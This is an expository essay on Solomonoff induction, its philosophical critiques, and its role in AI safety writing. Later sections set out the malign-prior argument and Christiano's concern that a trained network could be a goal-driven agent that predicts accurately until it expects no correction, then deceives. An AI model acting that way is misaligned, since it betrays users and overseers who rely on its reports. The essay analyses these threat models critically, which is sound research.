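Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the theory's defenders rely on two replies that do not work together. When critics object that the predictions depend on the choice of universal machine, defenders reply that the differences disappear with enough data. Any two universal priors dominate each other, and a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that their predictions therefore converge with probability 1. When critics object that nobody can compute the predictions, defenders reply that approximations are good enough. But two computable approximations need not converge, so the first reply does not carry over to them.

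Suppose one predictor uses Laplace's rule, and another gives half its starting weight to Laplace's rule and half to the hypothesis that 0 and 1 alternate forever, beginning with 0. After 0101010101, the first predictor gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, and the second gives it more than 99.9%. Their predictions will never converge if the alternation continues. Every computable predictor gives some computable sequence probability zero. If acceptable approximations had to agree about which sequences are impossible, they would therefore all rule out some computable sequences in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

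A referee suggested to Neth that an agent's real prior is the universal one and that the computable approximations are only tools for estimating it, as an engineer uses 3.14 for π. Neth doubts that a person or a machine can have an incomputable prior, since anything physical can presumably act only on a computable one.

A better response is to give up the claim that the machine doesn't matter. Solomonoff had already done so, arguing that a predictor's prior knowledge enters through the choice of machine. Neth accepts that the dilemma is not a new problem for people who think priors reflect personal assumptions. It is a serious problem for anyone who presents the universal prior as objective and also wants to use it.

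### Does the theorem support Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. Solomonoff's theory seems to justify it, since its predictor gives more weight to short programs and provably succeeds. Sterkenburg replies that the predictor succeeds because of dominance, and that it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds.

The proof supports him, because its first step assumes only that the source has a weight w greater than zero. The total squared error is then at most -(ln w)/2. If you swap the weights of a 10-bit rule and a 1,000-bit rule, the limit on the error rises from about 3.5 to about 347 for the short rule and falls by the same amount for the long one. The predictor still converges on the truth in both cases.

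Sterkenburg also showed, in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, that the definition does not need a fair coin. If a universal machine's input bits came from a coin that lands 1 nine times in ten, a program of ten 1s would have a probability of about 0.35, while an equally long program of ten 0s would have a probability of one in ten billion. Yet the set of priors obtained from all suitable universal machines is exactly the same as with a fair coin.

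Defenders of the razor can answer that speed matters as well as eventual success. The weights can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1,024 rules can have a weight of 1/1,024 or more, and nearly all rules must have tiny weights and high limits. Compared with any computable scheme, weighting by program length gives every rule at least a fixed fraction of the weight that scheme gives it. No computable scheme can therefore improve on its limits by more than a constant.

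This is an advantage, but the constant can be large, and length still depends on the machine. Sterkenburg notes that any set of weights corresponds to the lengths of descriptions in some code. Every predictor therefore gives more weight to what is simple in its own code. For the razor to be useful, you need a reason to prefer a particular code. The theorem implies that a source with a short program is quick to learn, but it does not establish whether the sources we meet have short programs.

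Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory is useful as a standard for practical methods. He thinks the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?" Solomonoff's own advice was somewhat more specific. Two established statistical methods, Minimum Description Length and Minimum Message Length, keep only the model that gives the shortest total description of the data. Solomonoff regarded them as approximations to his theory and warned that they are overconfident when several models are about equally good. He also recommended keeping the rejected models, because their parts may be useful in the next problem.

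### Predicting only some of the bits

The 1978 limit depends on the complexity of the whole source, which is a problem when only part of the data is predictable. In 00 11 00 00 11, every second bit repeats the one before it. The other bits might come from an extremely complex source, or one that no program can describe. You would still hope that the predictor learns to predict the repeated bits.

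The method does learn to predict the predictable bits, but more slowly than one might expect. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, proved that for some computable patterns the total error on these bits grows without limit, though very slowly. The total of the squared errors is finite. For a pattern with a k-bit program, the upper limit on that total grows roughly as 2^(2k), so 10 more bits raise it by a factor of about a million. They don't know whether this limit can be lowered for patterns in general.

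They got a much lower limit on the error for classification, where the sequence alternates between items and their labels and only the labels matter. Their example is telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but a realistic distribution over films would be extremely complex, so the 1978 theorem gives a limit too high to be useful. If a k-bit program can compute the labels within a fixed time, the limit on their total squared error grows only a little faster than k³, however complex the films are. Going from 100 bits to 110 raises the limit by about a third, ignoring a small logarithmic factor.

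These results require rescaled predictions. Without rescaling, some versions of the predictor never converge on certain sequences of repeated bits, because they keep assigning probability to the possibility that the sequence has ended.

### Efficient prediction and cryptography

Time limits also offer a way around incomputability. The time-bounded complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. You can compute it by trying every program, but that takes far too long. Goldberg and colleagues describe a 2026 theorem that assumes a fast method for estimating this complexity well enough to distinguish strings that have a short, fast program from strings that have no short program, fast or slow. Such a method would let you predict any source that itself runs fast, in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

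The method in the proof draws random programs with a time limit and predicts from those that reproduce the data. Reproducing a long history this way can take exponential time, so the method splits the history into blocks. The programs receive the earlier blocks as input and have to reproduce only the current, short block. For most blocks this is fast enough.

Putnam's argument doesn't rule this out, because the sequence that defeats such a predictor takes longer to compute than the time limit allows. However, the proved data requirement for the fast method is far larger than for Solomonoff's. If the source has an s-bit program and predictions must be within 0.1 of the truth on 90% of the steps, Solomonoff's method needs about 1,000 × s observations, leaving out constants. The proved requirement for the fast method is about 100 billion × s, multiplied by the square of the number of bits in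 each observation. Whether the fast method can work with as little data as Solomonoff's is an open problem.

The assumption is also very strong. Modern cryptography depends on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and uses them to produce strings that look random but come from short, fast programs. A fast method for recognising such strings would break the cryptography. So if secure cryptography exists, no fast method can estimate time-bounded complexity in this way, and, as Goldberg and colleagues note, learning problems this general have no efficient solution.

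## How did the theory enter writing on AI safety, and what is it used to argue?

Solomonoff was thinking about how to control intelligent machines long before AI safety was a field. An abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff* describes a 1967 report that compared supervising them to dealing with ambitious subordinates, and proposed a remedy. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, tried to estimate how soon they would arrive. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every four years, and that it would double faster as artificial computer scientists joined the human ones. Let c be the size of the combined community, starting from 1. Let R be yearly spending on the machines, where R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price. Then

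dc/dt = A(c² - 1)/2 + R

with A = (ln 2)/4. Since growth depends on the square of c, c becomes infinite in a finite time, about 11 years if R is 0.1. Solomonoff thought the equations would break down before then, but that a hundredfold increase was very likely. He expected the 11 years to begin around 2025.

Solomonoff compared the machines' effect on society to that of relativity, aeroplanes, lasers and digital computers all arriving in one year. He hoped the machines would explain each new technology, and thought people would be foolish to use one that nobody could understand. He also expected machines to predict the results of social action, but saw a difficulty when publishing a prediction changes the outcome. For example, either of two predictions, that many people will be hurt or that nobody will be, might come true if published. Someone would have to choose between them or give the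 machine "ethical guidelines" for doing so.

None of this depends on algorithmic probability. The theory reached AI safety mainly through Marcus Hutter, who extended it from prediction to action.

### AIXI and LessWrong

In 2000 Hutter defined AIXI, an agent that combines Solomonoff induction with the pursuit of reward. He developed it further in a 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and print observations and rewards. AIXI weights the programs that fit its history in the same way as Solomonoff induction, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

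Suppose AIXI has two buttons and only two programs remain. Both programs predict a reward of 1 for pressing the left button. The 10-bit program predicts a reward of 5 for pressing the right button, while the 12-bit program predicts that pressing it once will bring a reward of -100 at every step from then on. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%. Pressing right is therefore worth 0.8 × 5 - 0.2 × 100 = -16 per step on average, so AIXI always presses left. Since both programs predict the reward it then receives, it never learns which is correct about the right button. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent may never see the evidence that would correct it. The choice of universal machine, which determines the programs' lengths, therefore matters even more for AIXI than for prediction.

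Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, brought the theory to a much larger audience. His 2007 essay *Occam's Razor*, which became part of the core reading of the forum LessWrong, uses it to explain why an angry god is a more complicated explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. People find the god easier to understand because they already know what anger is, but a program that simulates an angry mind would be far longer than one that calculates electromagnetic fields.

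On LessWrong, the universal prior became a common standard of ideal reasoning. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) describes starting from the intuition that the prior was "doing epistemics properly", so people should take a strange possibility seriously if the prior gave it significant weight. In toy models of advanced AI, a commenter on the post mostly uses a version of the prior that limits program length and running time.

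### A predictor outside its world

The universal prior covers only worlds that a program can simulate, and no program can compute the universal prior. An exact Solomonoff predictor therefore can't exist in any of the worlds the prior covers. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy points this out in a review posted under Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

A real agent is a small part of its world and runs on hardware that the world can damage. It can't hold a complete simulation of the world, because the simulation would have to include both the agent and itself. In AIXI's hypotheses, by contrast, the actions come from outside the program. AIXI can predict that its rewards will stop if a hammer hits a certain computer, but it can't represent that this computer chooses its actions. Its closest hypothesis to its own death is a program that stops printing. Jarryd Martin, Tom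 Everitt and Hutter suggested in 2016 that the prior's missing probability could be interpreted as the chance of death.

The outside position also affects pure prediction. For a Solomonoff predictor, the data could as easily come from inside a star as from a camera on a robot, and a program needs extra bits to specify the camera. Wyeth notes that people know anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but the universal prior doesn't include this knowledge. This is partly why he came to take more seriously an argument he had previously rejected.

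### The argument that the prior is malign

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that anyone who used the universal prior for important decisions could be handing control of those decisions to beings in simulated worlds. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a possible use, in which people give a predictor data from a sensor and arrange for the next data to be what someone writes after thinking in a sealed room for a year. The prediction gives them the answer without the wait. As Xu sets it out, Christiano's argument has five premises.

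1. Some short programs simulate worlds in which intelligent life evolves. The prior ignores running time, so simulating billions of years costs nothing extra. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to life and an instruction to read the output from one cell might take about 16 bytes, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.
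2. The inhabitants can control what the program prints. They work out the laws of their world and guess which places a short program would read. If a program read our own world by printing 1 whenever there was a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, we could control its output by moving iron.
3. They want to influence other worlds. Control over predictions gives them control over the decisions people base on those predictions, which is useful for almost any goal.
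4. They can predict what the user will see. They simulate worlds in which people use the prior, and print the data those people are about to receive. At an important decision they print something false that serves their own ends.
5. Their program has a large share of the weight among the programs that fit the data. An honest program needs extra bits to specify which data in its world to print. The inhabitants also have to choose among many possible targets, but they can ignore the ones that don't matter to them. Xu guesses that one world in a million to one in a billion uses a universal machine that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the rest raises their weight on the remaining targets by a factor of a billion to a trillion, which is worth 30 to 40 bits.

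In the sealed-room case, the simulated beings could predict the sensor data correctly and then replace the person's answer with instructions for a program that serves their interests. One simulated world is enough to cause this if its program is short compared with the programs that predict the data equally well without changing the answer.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't prevent this, since a single false prediction may use up very little of the total error that the theorem allows. The program loses its weight when the true data arrive, but by then the user may have acted. A commenter on Wyeth's post makes the same point about the time-limited version, saying that a hypothesis with its own goals can wait indefinitely before predicting falsely.

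### Objections and replies

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and later deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts well. The code contains only the laws and starting conditions of a world, and the inhabitants decide for themselves when to deceive, so the deception doesn't have to be written into the code.

Others expect the influence of different civilisations to cancel out, because they want different things. Xu answers that weight falls so quickly with program length that the simplest world may dominate any given decision. If a hundred worlds had equal influence, each could act with 1% probability, so usually no more than one or two would interfere. This assumes a great deal of cooperation between civilisations that can never communicate.

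The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a more serious objection in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* The simulated beings live inside a program, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can simulate people who use a practical substitute. A practical method would favour fast programs, and theirs is extremely slow because it has to run a whole universe before it prints anything useful. The beings can therefore influence the universal prior, whose users they can't predict, but not the practical methods they can study. Simulating a user whose method runs the beings' own program also creates a problem of self-reference, because the simulation then contains a slower copy of itself and never catches up with the present.

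One reply compares the simulators to one of ten experts on a panel advising a government. The expert can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and exploit this, without building a copy of the government. Nostalgebraist answers that a small departure from an ideal can change the result completely. For example, an idealised model of airflow may leave out the thin layer of air next to a wing, which is crucial for predicting the forces on the wing. The panel example shows that rough knowledge can be enough for manipulation, but not that the simulators could predict a distant user's data bit by bit, as they must to keep their weight.

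Penalising slow programs would reduce the danger but may not remove it. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argues that a fast program can find and run a second program that was not selected for speed, and that this second program could be malign.

In a 2025 reassessment, Wyeth discusses a version of the argument by the researcher Wei Dai. In it, a civilisation fills its universe with a trillion copies of our planet, each with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. Giving the location of one copy takes about as many bits as giving the location of the real planet in its own universe, so each copy has about the same weight as the real one. Together the copies far outweigh the real planet, provided that civilisations like ours fairly often go on to run such simulations.

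Wyeth found no obvious logical flaw, but thinks the argument relies on strong assumptions about the simulators. Their world must be simple and must produce life fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take many bits. They must have vast computing power and care intensely about universes they can never visit. The user's world must also be computable, and preferably simple. As crucial moments pass without interference, the user should also gradually conclude that nobody will interfere. Wei Dai answers that the simulators can stop each altered copy and start a new one from the latest untouched history, so the total weight of the copies doesn't fall. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

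That seems right for the prior as Solomonoff defined it, if only because nobody can use it. The numbers in the argument are guesses, and the conclusion depends on a difference between two program lengths that nobody knows how to calculate. But some people think the danger is more general. David Matolcsi (2024), in "The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument, calls the part about Solomonoff induction "not particularly load-bearing". Kosoy expects the problem in any sufficiently powerful AI that favours simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason about which civilisations might be simulating it.

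### Trained networks and simplicity

Neural networks are programs with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes until the outputs fit the examples. A huge number of parameter settings usually fit, and they can produce different outputs on new cases. If networks favour simple solutions much as the universal prior does, some of these arguments might apply to real systems.

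Sterkenburg discusses evidence for such a preference from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, a 2025 paper by Chris Mingard and colleagues. They studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which give a 0 or a 1 for every possible input of a fixed number of bits. With three input bits there are eight inputs, so a function is a list of eight answers, such as 00000000 or 01101001. Choosing a network's parameters at random picks out a function, and the probability of getting each function this way is the network's prior. Mingard and colleagues estimated each function's complexity, K̃, with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by exploiting repeated pieces. They found that the prior roughly follows 2^-K̃. The result hardly changed when they drew the parameters from different distributions, and it was similar with other measures of complexity.

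If the patterns in real data are simple in the same sense, this preference would help explain why networks do well on examples they haven't seen. Mingard and colleagues see a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction, since both include every hypothesis in principle and give exponentially more weight to simpler ones. But Lempel-Ziv compression detects only some kinds of pattern. A short program can generate the digits of π, for example, but the digits contain few of the repetitions that Lempel-Ziv relies on.

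Another approach is to teach networks to imitate the universal prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of programs run on universal machines, to expose the networks to a very wide range of computable patterns.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, proved a mathematical connection. Their theorem concerns a statistical model with adjustable parameters and its Bayesian evidence, which is the average probability the model gives the data over all parameter settings, weighted by a prior. They constructed a machine that uses random input bits to pick a region of parameter space, keeps narrowing the region, and prints each observation with the probabilities that hold at its centre. At step t the narrowing is fine enough to change the logarithm of the probability by at most 1/t². Since 1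 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the machine's probability for any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the evidence. The universal prior dominates this machine, as it dominates every other, so under standard technical conditions

-ln P(data) ≤ nL + λ ln n - (m - 1) ln ln n + constant

Here n is the number of observations, L is the average loss at the best parameters, and the constant, which does not grow with n, includes the length of the model's description. The learning coefficient λ measures the model's effective complexity, and m is a whole number that also depends on the model's geometry. For an ordinary model with ten parameters, λ is 5, and λ ln n is about 50 bits after 1,000 observations. When many parameter settings give the same predictions, as in neural networks, λ can be smaller. If λ is 2, λ ln n is about 20 bits after the same number of observations.

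The theorem gives only an upper limit on -ln P, since the data may have a much shorter description of some other kind. It also applies to averaging over all parameters, while ordinary training adjusts one set of parameters step by step, so it doesn't determine which solution training will find.

### From simple programs to simple goals

Christiano has used simplicity to argue about what goals trained networks will have. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that training examples can't settle how a network answers questions whose answers nobody can check, so its behaviour on those questions depends on which solutions are simple for a network. One candidate is an agent that has a simple goal of its own and makes accurate predictions because they help it reach that goal. It fits the training data as well as an honest predictor does, but it may stop giving accurate answers, even though it still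 could, once it expects that nobody will penalise or alter it any more. Christiano attributes the problem to networks using the "wrong universal prior".

The reasoning closely resembles the malign-prior argument, with an agent inside a network in place of a civilisation inside a program. It avoids nostalgebraist's objection, since the agent only has to understand its own training, not an incomputable prior. But it works only if an agent with a simple goal is simpler for a network to encode than honest prediction is, and a preference for compressible Boolean functions is weak evidence of that. "Tell the truth" and "get approval" are about equally short in English, but nobody knows how their lengths compare when they are encoded in a network's parameters.

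Calling neural networks approximations to Solomonoff induction doesn't distinguish them from any other computable method because, as Sterkenburg points out, all of them are approximations under some choice of universal machine. For example, you can design a universal machine on which every program within some limit of length and running time runs a predictor that always gives a probability of 0.7 that the next bit is 1. An approximation that uses only those programs will make the same prediction every time and never learn from the data.

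Sterkenburg accepts that Mingard and colleagues' finding is interesting and possibly significant, because it identifies a particular preference in particular networks. He thinks the useful next step is to find out which kinds of data that preference suits. Christiano's argument needs similar evidence about goals, starting with which ones a network can represent most simply.
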